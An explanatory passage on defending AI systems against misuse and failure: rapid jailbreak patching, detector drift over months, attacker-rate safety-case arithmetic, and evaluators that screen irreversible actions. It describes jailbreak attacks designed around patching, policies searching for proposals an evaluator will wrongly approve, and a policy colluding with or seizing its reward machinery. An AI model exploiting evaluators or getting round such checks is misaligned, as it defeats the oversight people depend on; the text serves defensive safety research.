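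The team used six published kinds of jailbreak against three chatbots. After one example of each kind, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions it had not seen more than 15-fold. Across both sorts of attack, the average success rate was 12% after training on only the observed examples and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. A list of forbidden text patterns, which a language model wrote from the same examples, also stopped most repeated attacks, but it lost more of its effect on altered versions than the classifier did.

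These numbers are encouraging for the first day after an attack. They are weaker evidence about the following month, because the team chose the altered versions in advance and nobody tried to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks around it.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides longer-term evidence. A detector trained on one month of labelled data got steadily worse over the next nine months as successful jailbreaks changed. Weekly human labelling would have been expensive, so the researchers retrained the detector on its own predictions. This could have reinforced its mistakes, but it worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version of the detector to detect most of the next ones. If a new kind of attack appeared suddenly, human labels would be necessary again.

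How much patching helps depends on how quickly an attacker can use the answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out a hypothetical developer's argument that its safeguards, which include a patch every 24 hours, are adequate. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers but can act on only five a day. He would need ten jailbreaks instead of one. The only known high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 system took 30 hours to find, so at that rate ten would take 300 hours. This calculation assumes that the operator notices every jailbreak within a day, that variants of a patched jailbreak are no quicker to find, and that the attacker doesn't ask all 50 questions on the first day.

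The same document points out that an ordinary red-teaming exercise would give misleading results for such a system, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak can run through every test question before the daily patch. It therefore proposes patching during the test after a set number of successful requests, equal to the most a real attacker could use in a day.

None of this helps if the first answer is enough to cause a disaster. The risk then depends on whether anyone finds a jailbreak at all, not on $q$ or $T$. Peng and colleagues say rapid response alone may be inadequate for such cases.

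### Decisions that nobody can undo

The chance of disaster from one irreversible decision is

$$\Pr(\text{disaster})=\Pr(\text{dangerous proposal})\times\Pr(\text{approval}\mid\text{dangerous proposal}) .$$

The second factor is the evaluator's residual failure rate, measured on the proposals it will actually face. Redwood's classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, but a researcher needed only about 40 minutes to write a blatant one that it missed. The 40-minute figure is more relevant if the proposing system searches for proposals that the evaluator will approve.

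A single final check has some protection that a training signal lacks. Gleave notes that the main system gets no reward for passing, may not know which tests to expect, and cannot practise on them. This protection disappears if developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again, which he thought likely because large models are expensive. If a check misses 5% of dangerous models and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous versions passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

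Developers can therefore protect the check by keeping it out of training. An evaluator that supplied the training signal makes a poor final check, because the policy has already had a whole training run of chances to exploit its errors. Gleave recommended that the main system should never be able to query an evaluator whose score it doesn't need for training, and that developers should not train on that evaluator's results. He also suggested using several independent checks of different kinds, such as adversarial testing and inspection of the model's internals, so that one can catch a problem that others miss.

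Irreversible decisions can also use a stricter threshold when they are rare enough for people to investigate every alarm, as when a company publishes model weights a few times a year. This is less practical for an AI agent that takes thousands of irreversible actions a day. If an evaluator misses one in 10,000 dangerous actions, the chance that it lets through at least one of 1,000 such actions is almost 10%.

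However, the evaluator does not have to be right about everything. Gleave gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model awards 1 point for reaching the destination, −10 for a crash, and, because of an error, 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. An attacker can make the car waste its passengers' time but cannot make a crash score well. Greenblatt similarly wrote that a reward model would be enough to filter high-stakes actions if it never gave a very bad output a decent score, though developers would still have to worry about the policy colluding with the evaluator or seizing control of the machinery that delivers the score.
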